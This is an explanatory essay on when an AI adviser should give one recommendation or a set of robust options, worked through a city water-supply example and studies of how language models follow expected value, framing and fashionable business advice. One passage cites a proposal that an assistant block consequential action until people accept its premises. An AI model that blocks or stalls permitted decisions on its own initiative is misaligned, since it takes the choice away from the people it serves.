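# Robust option sets versus single best answers in AI decision support

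## Background: uncertainty without agreed probabilities, and advice from AI

A robust option set is a short list of courses of action that an adviser offers instead of a single recommendation, so that the person deciding has an acceptable choice even if the adviser's picture of the future is wrong. The idea comes from public planning, where analysts have used it for water supply, flood defence and military strategy. It applies equally to AI advisers. An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a language model with or without tools such as search and code, that recommends actions to a person who makes the decision.

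Suppose a city asks an AI adviser how to secure its water supply for the next few decades. The city could build an intake on the river, build a reservoir, repair its leaking pipes, or build a desalination plant. Each option's payoff depends largely on the future climate, so the adviser works out the payoffs in three futures. A future, which many planners call a scenario, is a set of assumptions about the uncertain factors that is detailed enough to give every option a score. The payoffs here are imaginary and show the net benefit to the city in millions of dollars.

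| Option | Wet future | Middle future | Dry future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: river intake | 100 | 60 | -40 |
| B: reservoir | 70 | 65 | 20 |
| C: leak repair | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D: desalination | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The intake is very valuable while the river runs high, but in a dry future the city will have bought pumps that stand idle for much of the year. Desalination is most valuable when other sources provide little water. Leak repair saves the same amount of water in any weather.

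### One answer from one set of probabilities

To get from the table to a recommendation, the adviser needs a rule. The standard one is to choose by expected value, the probability-weighted average of an option's payoffs: multiply the payoff in each future by the probability of that future, and add up the results. Say the adviser puts the probability of the wet future at 0.5, the middle one at 0.3 and the dry one at 0.2. Then:

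- A: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × (-40) = 60
- B: 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.2 × 20 = 58.5
- C: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 40
- D: 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 39

Option A, the river intake, has the highest average payoff under one stated set of probabilities. This makes it the expected-value optimum, so the usual answer is "choose A".

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the American research institute RAND, call this procedure "predict-then-act". They grant that it is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. The key assumption here is that somebody has the right probabilities. A beats B by only 1.5 million dollars, and if the adviser shifts two percentage points of probability from the wet future to the dry one, B beats A by 57.5 million dollars to 57.2 million. It is hard to see how anyone could know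 the chance of a dry climate decades from now that precisely.

Regret is a different way to score a choice, and it needs no probabilities. In a given future, the regret of an option is the payoff of the best available option minus the payoff of the option chosen:

regret(option, future) = best payoff in that future − payoff of the option in that future

Lempert and colleagues take the formula for regret from the statistician L. J. Savage. They describe it as the comparison people in the future would make between the result they got and the one perfect foresight would have brought. In the water example, the best payoffs in millions of dollars are 100 in the wet future (from A), 65 in the middle future (from B) and 70 in the dry future (from D). If the city builds the intake and the future is dry, it gets -40 when it could have had 70, so its regret is 110 million dollars. If the future is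 wet, its regret is zero.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Economists have long asked when someone is justified in assigning probabilities like the adviser's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. Knight called everything else "uncertainty". In Knight's view, people usually don't know the distribution because the situation is too nearly unique to group with others. An insurer of ten thousand houses can count how many burn each year, but a city choosing its water supply for the 2060s faces a single future climate and has no similar past cases to count.

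Knight noted that a person facing a single case forms an opinion of the odds anyway and "feels" toward it as toward any other probability, so the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how that person acts in that case. An AI adviser does more or less the same when it supplies three probabilities for the climate, so the distinction alone gives the city no reason to decide differently. The practical problem arises when the city council, the water company and the farmers upstream all have to live with the same decision and each has a different opinion of the odds.

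Disagreement of that kind is built into the modern definition. Deep uncertainty, as Lempert and colleagues define it, exists when analysts do not know the following things, or when the people who share the decision disagree about them:

1. the models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another, and so how actions lead to outcomes;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
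3. how to value the outcomes.

Any one of these disagreements is enough, and each affects a different part of the city's calculation. If hydrologists disagree about how fast a reservoir refills after a drought, they disagree about the payoffs in the table. If the farmers think a dry future is unlikely and the climate scientists do not, they may agree on the payoffs but weight them differently. If half the council thinks a living river is worth more than cheap water, the two halves mean different things by "payoff". Better climate forecasts would help with the weights but would not resolve the disagreement about the river.

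The city also cannot expect to settle the matter by averaging everyone's probabilities. Lempert and colleagues expect the contending parties to choose the subjective probabilities that best support the position they already favour. A lone user of an AI adviser has no such opponents but may still be in deep uncertainty under the "do not know" half of the definition. The adviser can always produce a number, but the adviser and the user may both lack good grounds for it.

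There are degrees of uncertainty between Knight's risk and complete ignorance. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), the field's open-access handbook, sets out four levels and gives everyday examples for most of them. At the first level, uncertainty is so small that hardly anyone measures it, as with regular mail delivery. The second can be handled with ordinary probability, as when choosing a supermarket queue. The third involves a few possible futures with no probabilities attached, as when someone keeps an umbrella in the car. At the fourth, deep uncertainty, there are very many plausible futures, or people know only that they do not know. The water example, with its three futures, is at the third level, but its three columns stand in for the hundreds to millions of simulated cases that Lempert and colleagues recommend.

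The handbook gives the Channel Tunnel between England and France as a real case of planners treating a deep uncertainty as a shallow one. Most of the passenger forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and the chance that ferry companies would cut their prices. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still carried less traffic than forecast. Wider error bars around the same forecast might not have helped much, because the model itself omitted these factors.

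### Where the planning methods came from

Most methods for such cases go back to RAND in the early 1990s. In 1993 Steven Bankes described exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a computer model on many different guesses to see what would follow from each, without treating any single run as a forecast. In the same year James Dewar and colleagues published Assumption-Based Planning, which the US Army used to find weak points in its long-range plans. A series of embarrassing long-term predictions formed part of the background to this work. Lempert and colleagues discuss World3, the computer model behind the "Limits to Growth" study of resources and population. Critics objected that it left out important feedbacks, such as rising prices leading people to use less of a scarce resource, and that different assumptions would have led to different conclusions.

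An older episode recounted in the same book shows why it helps to consider many futures. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One predicted that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another expected a three-hour working day. Some of the 74 predicted rather well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would. A varied collection of futures has a fair chance of including one close to the truth, and a plan that works across the whole collection does not require anyone to pick the right one in advance.

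The work spread from RAND mainly through water and climate planning. In November 2015, about 100 researchers and practitioners met in Delft, where the cases on the programme included the Thames 2100 study in Britain, the Dutch Delta Programme and New Zealand's shift toward adaptive planning. According to the *Report from the Third workshop on Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Haasnoot, Lawrence and colleagues, 2016), the participants endorsed the launch of a Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU Society) at the end of the meeting and elected its first officers in December. The society now uses a slightly wider definition of deep uncertainty, which includes disagreement about which consequences to consider.

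The family of methods is by now fairly large. These are the main members:

| Method | What its users do |
|---|---|
| Assumption-Based Planning | Find the assumptions on which a plan depends, and add actions that protect the plan if one of them fails. |
| Exploratory modelling | Run a model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each. |
| Scenario discovery | Search the simulated futures for simple conditions that describe where a strategy fails. |
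| Robust Decision Making (RDM) | Run candidate strategies through many simulated futures, find where they fail, and revise them. |
| Dynamic adaptive planning | Start with an initial plan, monitor how events develop, and respond when an indicator reaches a preset trigger value. |
| Dynamic adaptive policy pathways | Map alternative routes into the future, with a change of action at each point where the current one would stop working. |
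| Info-gap decision theory | Work out how far reality can depart from the best estimate before an option fails to meet its requirement. |
| Engineering options analysis | Put a money value on technical flexibility, such as room to enlarge a plant later. |
| Decision scaling | Fix the acceptable level of performance, find the conditions in which the current plan falls below it, and attach probabilities to those conditions only if needed. |

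Of this family of methods, RDM matters most for AI advisers because it is a general procedure for testing and improving a recommendation. Its users run computer models "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions" (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

This work has been slow and expensive, and language models may change that. Before analysts can test anything, they have to turn residents' and officials' plain-language descriptions into a computer model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant do a first version of this job on two standard problems: how much pollution to release into a lake each year, and how a wind-power producer should bid in an electricity market. ChatGPT identified the goals, possible actions and uncertainties, then wrote a working simulation in Python. The results were acceptable after a few rounds of human correction.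 Pei and colleagues consider language models unreliable at long chains of reasoning, and so better suited to be decision aids than stand-alone planners. Stronger models have since appeared, so the results are better read as a lower bound on what AI can do here. The experiment also ends once the simulation is written, so it doesn't address what the adviser should then recommend to the person who asked.

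### Two meanings of "several robust options"

One natural proposal is for the adviser to offer several robust options instead of a single best one. The phrase "several robust options" has two meanings, which lead to different lists of options.

A robust option performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. Lempert and colleagues measure "acceptably" by regret, calling a strategy robust if its regret stays small in most futures and under the different value systems of the people involved. Other analysts set a fixed performance threshold. In the first meaning of "robust option set", every option in the set is robust in this sense. If the city will accept any option that ends up no more than 60 million dollars behind the best one in each future, the reservoir (B) and leak repair (C) pass. The intake fails in the dry future and desalination fails in the wet one, so the adviser shows B and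 C.

On the other meaning, robustness belongs to the list as a whole. A covering set is an option set in which every future has at least one good option, though no single option need be robust. The intake and the desalination plant, the very pair that has just failed the test, make an excellent covering set: A is the best option in the wet future and only 5 million behind in the middle one, and D is the best in the dry future. (Showing both is not advice to build both. That would be a fifth option, with payoffs of its own.)

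Which list is more useful depends on what the city knows or can still learn. If it has to commit this year and knows nothing the adviser doesn't, B and C are safer, because either one would leave it at most 60 million dollars behind. A and D are more useful if the city can wait for better evidence about rainfall, or if its engineers know something about the river that the adviser doesn't. If the city has to guess between A and D, a wrong guess can cost it 110 million dollars. An adviser that described them only as "two robust options" would have misled the city badly, even though the pair is robust in one legitimate sense.

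Anyone who builds or relies on an AI adviser has to work out when a set of options serves the person better than a single answer, how to build the set, how to present it so the person understands what kind of set it is, and how to test whether it improves people's decisions.

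## When one best answer is enough and when it is not

The designer of an AI adviser has to decide early on whether it should work out the single best answer or look for options that hold up if its assumptions turn out wrong. Both sides of this debate agree about the easy cases. Lempert and three co-authors wrote in 2006 that analysts should clearly look for the optimal strategy when risks are well defined, and that robustness "may be preferable" when uncertainties are deep. The two sides disagree about what to do when the probabilities are poor. In *Tough enough?* (2020), a study of the planning methods, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad contrast the case for robustness with John Broome's advice that climate policymakers stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

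### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose everyone in the water example accepts 0.3 as the probability of the middle future, but they disagree about how to divide the remaining 0.7 between wet and dry. The expected values, in millions of dollars, then come out like this:

| Probability of wet, middle, dry | A: river intake | B: reservoir | C: leak repair | D: desalination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
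| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 60 | 58.5 | 40 | 39 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 53 | 56 | 40 | 41.5 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 18 | 43.5 | 40 | 54 |

The recommendation to build the intake is as fragile as it looked earlier, because moving five percentage points of probability from wet to dry puts the reservoir ahead, 56 to 53.

A Bayesian, someone who expresses every uncertainty as a probability and chooses by expected value, can reply with good reason that if the probabilities in the second row are right and the city builds the intake anyway, it gives up only 3 million dollars of expected value. The loss is small because the best option changes where two options have nearly equal expected value, which is where choosing the wrong one loses the least.

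The Bayesian can also say that the fear of losing 40 million belongs in the utility function, which measures how much each payoff matters to the city. The city can then be cautious and still maximize expected utility. If a million lost matters 1.2 times as much as a million gained, the intake scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 − 0.2 × 48 = 58.4 at the original probabilities, slightly less than the reservoir's 58.5.

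I think both replies work for small errors only.

If the last row of the table is the right one to use, the intake is worth 18 million dollars and desalination 54 million, so choosing the intake costs the city 36 million. The important quantities are how wrong the probabilities could be and how much the recommended option loses over that whole range, and an adviser can work these out for any recommendation. A cautious utility function doesn't remove the problem, because the city still multiplies the loss by a probability that may be wrong.

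Advocates of robustness also make a political argument. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that prediction-based analysis can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when experts and decision-makers are both sure to be surprised. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) recommends managing uncertainty through the choice of action rather than relying on science to reduce all of it. Doss-Gollin (2026), in the engineering lecture *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, summarizes an earlier paper by Lempert and Michael Schlesinger as arguing that whoever controls the probability assumptions controls the policy conclusion. In the water example, an adviser that puts the dry future at 0.20 has effectively chosen the intake before the council meets.

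The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2002 that risk managers need probabilities to set priorities. A city that gave every imaginable future equal attention would spend as much on an unlikely danger as on a likely one.

### Why the top-scoring option tends to disappoint

Errors in the payoffs cause a different problem. Suppose three options are each truly worth 50 million dollars, and the adviser's estimate of each is equally likely to be 10 million too high or 10 million too low. The estimates are right on average, but the adviser recommends the option with the highest one. That estimate will be 60 million unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. The winning estimate therefore averages 7/8 × 60 + 1/8 × 40 = 57.5 million, and the city should expect to get 7.5 million less than the adviser estimated. With ten such options, the expected shortfall is almost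 the full 10 million. A language model can produce ten options as easily as three, so this is a hazard for AI advisers.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. The curse is worst when the options are close. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, give figures for three options, measured in standard deviations of the estimating error:

| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
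|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the overestimate at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

This is not yet an argument against choosing by expected value. As a post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), points out, the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, only expecting too much from them. The ranking itself can change, though, when some estimates are less reliable than others. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which in its simplest form pulls each estimate toward the average for projects of its kind:

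adjusted estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = variance among projects / (variance among projects + variance of the estimating error)

Suppose water projects of this kind are worth 45 million dollars on average. If the estimating error for the intake varies as much as the projects themselves do, k is 1/2 and the intake's estimate falls from 60 to 52.5. If the error variance for the reservoir is a third as large, k is 3/4 and the reservoir's estimate falls from 58.5 to about 55.1, which is now the higher of the two. A careful Bayesian can therefore reach the cautious choice without a new rule. The correction needs a record of similar projects, though, which Knight thought people usually lack.

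### Does a rational person need a single set of probabilities?

The statistician L. J. Savage gave the best-known argument for answering yes in 1954. Savage started from a person's preferences among options, without assuming any probabilities, and required them to meet a few conditions. One condition, completeness, is that the person can rank any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability function. A city that does not act as if it had probabilities must therefore break at least one condition, though each looks sensible.

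In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability function fits. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportions. A person picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with the known mix. To fit this preference, black and red would both have to be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, but their probabilities must add up to 100%.

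Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1989, explain these choices by giving the person a set of probability functions. The person values each option at its lowest expected utility over the set, then takes the option for which this figure is highest:

value of an option = lowest expected utility of that option over all probability functions in the set

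They derive the rule from their own conditions, which weaken one of the standard conditions and add an aversion to uncertainty. If the city's set runs from the first row of the table above to the last, the lowest values are 18 for the intake, 43.5 for the reservoir, 40 for leak repair and 39 for desalination. The city builds the reservoir because its lowest value is the highest of the four.

The result depends heavily on how wide the set of probability functions is. If the city admits every possible probability function, each option's value is its worst payoff, and leak repair wins with 40. A Bayesian can object that no beliefs would justify this choice. The average of the reservoir and desalination payoffs is 45, 57.5 and 45 in the three futures, so at least one of the two options has an expected value above 40 under any probabilities.

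Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) raise a further objection about new information in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A person wins if the ball drawn is yellow, and must also bet on either red or black. In advance, the maxmin rule favors red, because "red or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds. The person then learns that the ball is not yellow. After updating every probability function in the set, the chance of red could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of black anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Black now has the better worst case, so the person switches to it. Someone who foresaw this switch would prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, and might even pay to avoid finding out.

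Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who turned down free data in this way should be embarrassed. They suspect that people make Ellsberg's choices by misapplying to urns a habit that serves them well when somebody else could rig the odds. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the odd results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Either way, an adviser that might steer its user away from free evidence is worrying. The objection doesn't automatically apply to minimax regret, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave aside.

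Savage's conditions have their own gap because they only require beliefs to be consistent. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?*, note that a person can meet every condition while being certain that smoking is harmless. They imagine a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The experts disagree, and a 90% chance of a working weapon within a year calls for a different decision from a 20% chance. Picking 90% just to have a probability would be a poor justification for war. The government could fall back on a default, such as peace, or plan for the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither is perfectly rational, and conclude that in some situations no perfectly rational choice exists.

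The same gap appears in AI training. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes small models that learn to state a belief and then choose the action with the highest expected utility under it. The training examples use each model's own belief, with no outside probability labels. This teaches models to act on their beliefs, which is valuable when the evidence is good, but it does not establish whether those beliefs deserve trust.

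An adviser also cannot assume that its user sides with Savage or with Ellsberg. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the investment choices of 154 people. A model with a single set of probabilities better fitted the choices of 44.8% of them, while a model that allows for attitudes to ambiguity better fitted the choices of 42.9%.

### What counts as robust enough

The planners' own rule is usually robust satisficing: choose an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of possibilities. Mogensen and Thorstad show that this can mean several things. The city could count futures or probability functions, and it could set a fixed threshold or a limit on regret. Here is how some of these readings work out in the water example, taking the probability of a dry future to lie between 0.2 and 0.5 wherever probabilities come in:

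| Reading | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Futures, fixed threshold | Payoff of at least 20 million | B, C and D pass in every future |
| Futures, regret limit | No more than 60 million behind the best option | B and C pass in every future |
| Probabilities, fixed threshold | Expected value of at least 45 million | B passes over 90% of the range, D 60%, A 36%, C 0% |
| Probabilities, best option only | Highest expected value | B wins over 59% of the range, D 35%, A 6% |

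The last reading is the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966. It is robust, but it optimises instead of satisficing.

Critics could object that percentages like these introduce probabilities without acknowledging them. Saying that the reservoir passes over 90% of the range requires treating every part of the range as equally important. That looks like a probability distribution over probabilities, which, as Savage had already observed, can be averaged into a single figure. Here the average probability of the dry future is 0.35, so the city appears to rely on that figure after rejecting 0.20 as unfounded.

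One possible answer is that the range describes an imprecise opinion, not a list of candidates of which one is true, so weights on its parts are not probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because planners often call the probabilities "unknown", as if correct ones existed. The answer is weaker still when the city counts futures, since exactly one future will happen. In Doss-Gollin's example, a dike passes in 70% of simulated futures if the analyst spreads sea-level rise evenly between 0 and 2 metres, and in 90% if most cases fall between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. The objection mostly does not apply to an option that passes in every future, because no weighting can change its score, though somebody still chose which futures to include.

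The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing as a way to stop searching once a good enough option turns up. Mogensen and Thorstad find that this rationale doesn't apply to planners, who compare strategies side by side. Taken literally, satisficing would even let the city choose an acceptable option over one that is better in every future. They suggest requiring options to be robust, then using other criteria to choose among those that are.

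Their better argument for a threshold compares probability functions to voters. Under the domain criterion, each function votes only for its favourite option, and the reservoir wins with 59%. But if the adviser lists two nearly identical reservoirs, one slightly better in wet conditions and the other in dry, they split the vote at about 30% each and desalination wins with 35%. If each function can instead approve every option above a fixed threshold, the two reservoirs no longer take votes from each other. This matters for an AI adviser because the number of versions of an idea it lists is largely arbitrary.

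The same argument counts against regret limits. If someone adds a giant river intake that pays 115 million dollars in a wet future, leak repair falls 75 million behind the best option and fails the limit of 60 million, although nothing about leak repair has changed. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to stability, and add that an outcome is still catastrophic even if nothing better was available. They also concede that some other voting rule, with no threshold, might be better than both.

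All of this treats robust satisficing as a rule of rational choice. It could instead be a procedure that happens to work well, but showing that would require a track record. Mogensen and Thorstad think the methods are too young to have one, since the decisions they inform play out over decades. AI advisers could provide some of this evidence, because they also advise on many small decisions whose results arrive within weeks. Success on those decisions would be only weak evidence that the methods work for decisions about reservoirs.

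### Finding out more first

The city can also put off the choice and investigate. The most that any study could be worth is the expected value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = expected payoff if the city learns the future before choosing − expected payoff of the best choice now

A city that knew the future would build the intake for a wet future, the reservoir for a middling one and the desalination plant for a dry one. At the original probabilities, its expected payoff would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.2 × 70 = 83.5 million dollars. Choosing the intake now gives an expected 60 million, so perfect information is worth 23.5 million. The intake's expected regret is also 23.5 million, because regret in each future is the difference between the best option's payoff and the intake's.

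Almost all of this value comes from learning whether the future will be dry. A study that revealed only that would be worth 22 million dollars. Real studies are sometimes wrong, and one that is right 80% of the time, whether the future is dry or not, would be worth only 9 million.

People who disagree about the probabilities may still agree to investigate. As the probability of a dry future goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the value of perfect information stays between about 20 and 29 million dollars, and the study that is right 80% of the time stays worth more than 6 million. Farmers and climate scientists who want different plants could therefore both support a 5-million-dollar study if waiting costs little. However, even perfect information about which of the three futures to expect would not help if a fourth happened.

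### Five questions before answering

An adviser can decide what kind of answer to give by asking five questions:

| Question | One answer is enough if | Options or more study are better if |
|---|---|---|
| How good are the probabilities? | Many similar cases support them, or the same option wins under all plausible ones. | Informed people disagree, and their figures favour different options. |
| Can the person reverse the choice? | Changing course is cheap. | The choice ties up money or land for years, or puts lives at risk. |
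| How large is the worst loss? | The person can absorb it. | It would ruin the person or cross a limit that they must respect. |
| Do the people affected agree on what a good outcome is? | They would score the outcomes alike. | They would score the same outcome differently. |
| What does delay cost? | Waiting costs more than new information is worth. | A study is worth more than the wait. |

The question about probabilities should come first. If one option is best under every plausible set of probabilities and by everyone's values, the adviser can recommend it. Poor probabilities alone are no reason to withhold a recommendation when the choice is easy to reverse, because trying something may be the quickest way to learn. Poor probabilities matter most when the choice is hard to undo and the potential loss is large. For such decisions, *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) proposes that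 an AI assistant block consequential action until people have explicitly accepted the premises that justify it. In the water example, the council would have to accept the estimate of a 20% chance of a dry future before acting on the advice to build the intake.

Suppose the water company asks whether to service its 400 pumps every year. Its records show that 5% of unserviced pumps fail in a year, against 1% of serviced ones. A service costs $200 and a failure costs $10,000. Servicing therefore saves an average of 0.04 × $10,000 = $400 per pump, and it would still be worthwhile if the true saving were just over $200. The company can stop next year if the results disappoint, and no single failure will hurt it much. The adviser should tell the company to service the pumps, since a list of alternatives would only waste its time.

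The choice of a new water source is different in nearly every way. The probabilities are contested, the plant will stand for decades, the worst loss is 40 million dollars, and the council disagrees about the river. If the city can wait without losing much, the adviser should recommend doing the rainfall study first. If the city has to commit now, the adviser can say that the reservoir's expected value is at most 10.5 million dollars below the best option's across the disputed range of probabilities. It should also show when the other plants would be better. If the middle future has a 30% chance, the intake is best when the chance of a dry future is below about 22%, and desalination is best when it is above about 40%.

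## What language models recommend when asked for a decision

Most people who ask a language model for advice describe their situation and ask what to do, without saying which decision rule to use, how cautious to be or whether to offer alternatives. A designer who wants an adviser to work through the five questions above needs to know what a model does without such instructions. Its default behavior depends mostly on how much of the problem the user has spelled out.

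### When the problem includes the odds

Models do well when the task defines success and gives the odds, or lets the player learn them by trial and error. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three standard psychology tests to 360 people and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one test, players draw cards from four decks with unknown payoffs. Two decks pay more per card but less in the long run. All five models settled on the better decks more reliably than people did. In another test, the experimenters hide a coin in one of ten boxes, and players see how many boxes are red and how many are blue before they bet on the colour of the box that hides it. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 outscored people, GPT-4o matched them, and Gemini did worse.

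"Near-optimal" here means close to the highest expected score. In the box test, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of the amount available whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, while people bet less when the odds were poor. At even money, a large bet at 6 to 4 gives the highest average winnings but carries a 40% chance of losing most of what the player has. Someone who plays many rounds can accept that risk, but a city that builds one plant has no later rounds in which to recover a loss.

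Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the same tendency in small open models. They offered the models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure sum, although nobody had told it to maximise money. Models without a reasoning mode often hardly responded to the difference in expected value. A reasoning model given the water table and the three probabilities will therefore probably recommend the intake unless the user asks for something else.

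This default is easy to override by accident. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer as a person feeling fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. A designer who gives an adviser a cautious personality may change its recommendations as well as its tone.

### When the odds are missing

Tak and colleagues also offered the models two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. One model that seemed indifferent was mostly picking the urn at a particular position in the list.

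This looks like the pattern Ellsberg described, but the test is weaker than Ellsberg's because the models could not choose their colour. Only red wins, so a chooser who put the chance of red in the unknown urn at 45% would also choose the known urn. Someone with no reason to expect more of either colour would rate the urns equally, so choosing the known one would not lower their average winnings. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model would give up money for known odds, which is the useful thing to know for the water example. A model would do this if, for instance, it recommended leak repair, with its certain 40 million dollars, over a reservoir with a higher but disputed average.

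Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely choices follow expected utility, using one number, α:

probability of choosing an option = exp(α × its expected utility) ÷ the sum of exp(α × expected utility) over all options

At α = 0 the chooser picks at random, and when α is large it almost always picks the best option. Suppose the water payoffs are rescaled so that the worst, -40, becomes 0 and the best, 100, becomes 1. At the original probabilities, a chooser with an α of 110 would then pick the intake about 76% of the time and the reservoir the rest. With an α of 52, it would pick the intake about 64% of the time.

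Helzner estimated roughly those two values for GPT-4o choosing among urn gambles at the lowest and highest settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. When choosing among insurance claims, GPT-4o also became less sensitive to expected utility at higher temperatures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend on either task, though the data could not rule one out. Helzner warns that α depends on the design of the experiment, so the water percentages only illustrate the scale. The method also can't identify an aversion to ambiguity, because a model that assigns a high probability to bad results from unknown urns would make the same choices as one that avoids unknown odds as such.

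These findings are compatible with the near-optimal results. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B followed expected value when it had the odds and strongly favoured the known urn when it didn't. A reasoning model can do the arithmetic if the problem contains the numbers. If the user leaves out the odds or the payoffs, the answer has to depend on something else, possibly the wording of the question.

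### The same odds in different words

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested how wording affects models' advice with FrameBench-HPS, a set of 2,880 prompts. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and gave each four probabilities of success. They phrased every probability as a gain, as a loss and in neutral terms. In one scenario, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that there won't be one. The model has to answer yes, no or uncertain.

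Across seven models, switching between the gain and loss versions changed the answer in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete groups, but it almost never turned a yes into a no or the reverse (0.6%). Loss wording usually moved the advice one step toward refusal. It changed "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 groups and "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. Ordinary randomness explains little of this. In a follow-up with three models, repeating an identical question changed the answer 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the wording switched.

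| Model | Groups in which the advice changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

GPT-4o-mini is old and by far the least steady, but among the other models in the table, newer or larger ones were not consistently steadier. For example, GPT-5 changed its advice more often than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini.

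These are not necessarily mistakes. The startup scenario doesn't say how much the person could gain or lose, so a 60% chance of a "positive" outcome isn't enough to decide on, and "uncertain" would be a defensible reply to either version. The problem is inconsistency in when the model gives that reply, which is the closest in this test to withholding a single recommendation. An adviser that relied on the model to determine when to withhold one would give some users a firm answer and others a hesitant one for the same odds.

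Stating both probabilities in every prompt (60% that it works, 40% that it doesn't) is a simple remedy. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the rate at which recommendations changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary randomness. Telling the model to look past the wording lowered the rate only to 22.8%. An adviser's software could restate the user's odds this way before sending them to the model. This would make the advice more consistent but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, not necessarily good.

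### The same strategy for every company

Wording matters less when a model leans strongly toward one answer. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to choose a side in seven common business dilemmas:

- explore new markets or exploit the existing business
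- centralise or decentralise authority
- favour short-term or long-term performance
- compete with rivals or collaborate with them
- pursue radical or incremental innovation
- offer a distinctive product or compete on cost
- automate work or use technology to support the workers

Each model answered 50 times. On most of the dilemmas, nearly all the models gave the same recommendation, favoring distinctive products, support for workers and the long term. They differed clearly only on the choice between exploring and exploiting.

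Romasanta and colleagues then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT with different prompts. They asked for pros and cons, told the model it was the manager, and promised it a reward. On the dilemmas about distinctive products and support for workers, no prompt reduced the favoured answer by as much as 2%. On the other five dilemmas, the prompts moved the answers by 22% on average, but most of that came from reversing the order of the options. In another 15,000 or more trials, they varied the type of company, such as a tech startup, a bank or a traditional construction firm, and how much detail they gave about it. This shifted the answers by 11% on average, either toward or away from the favoured side.

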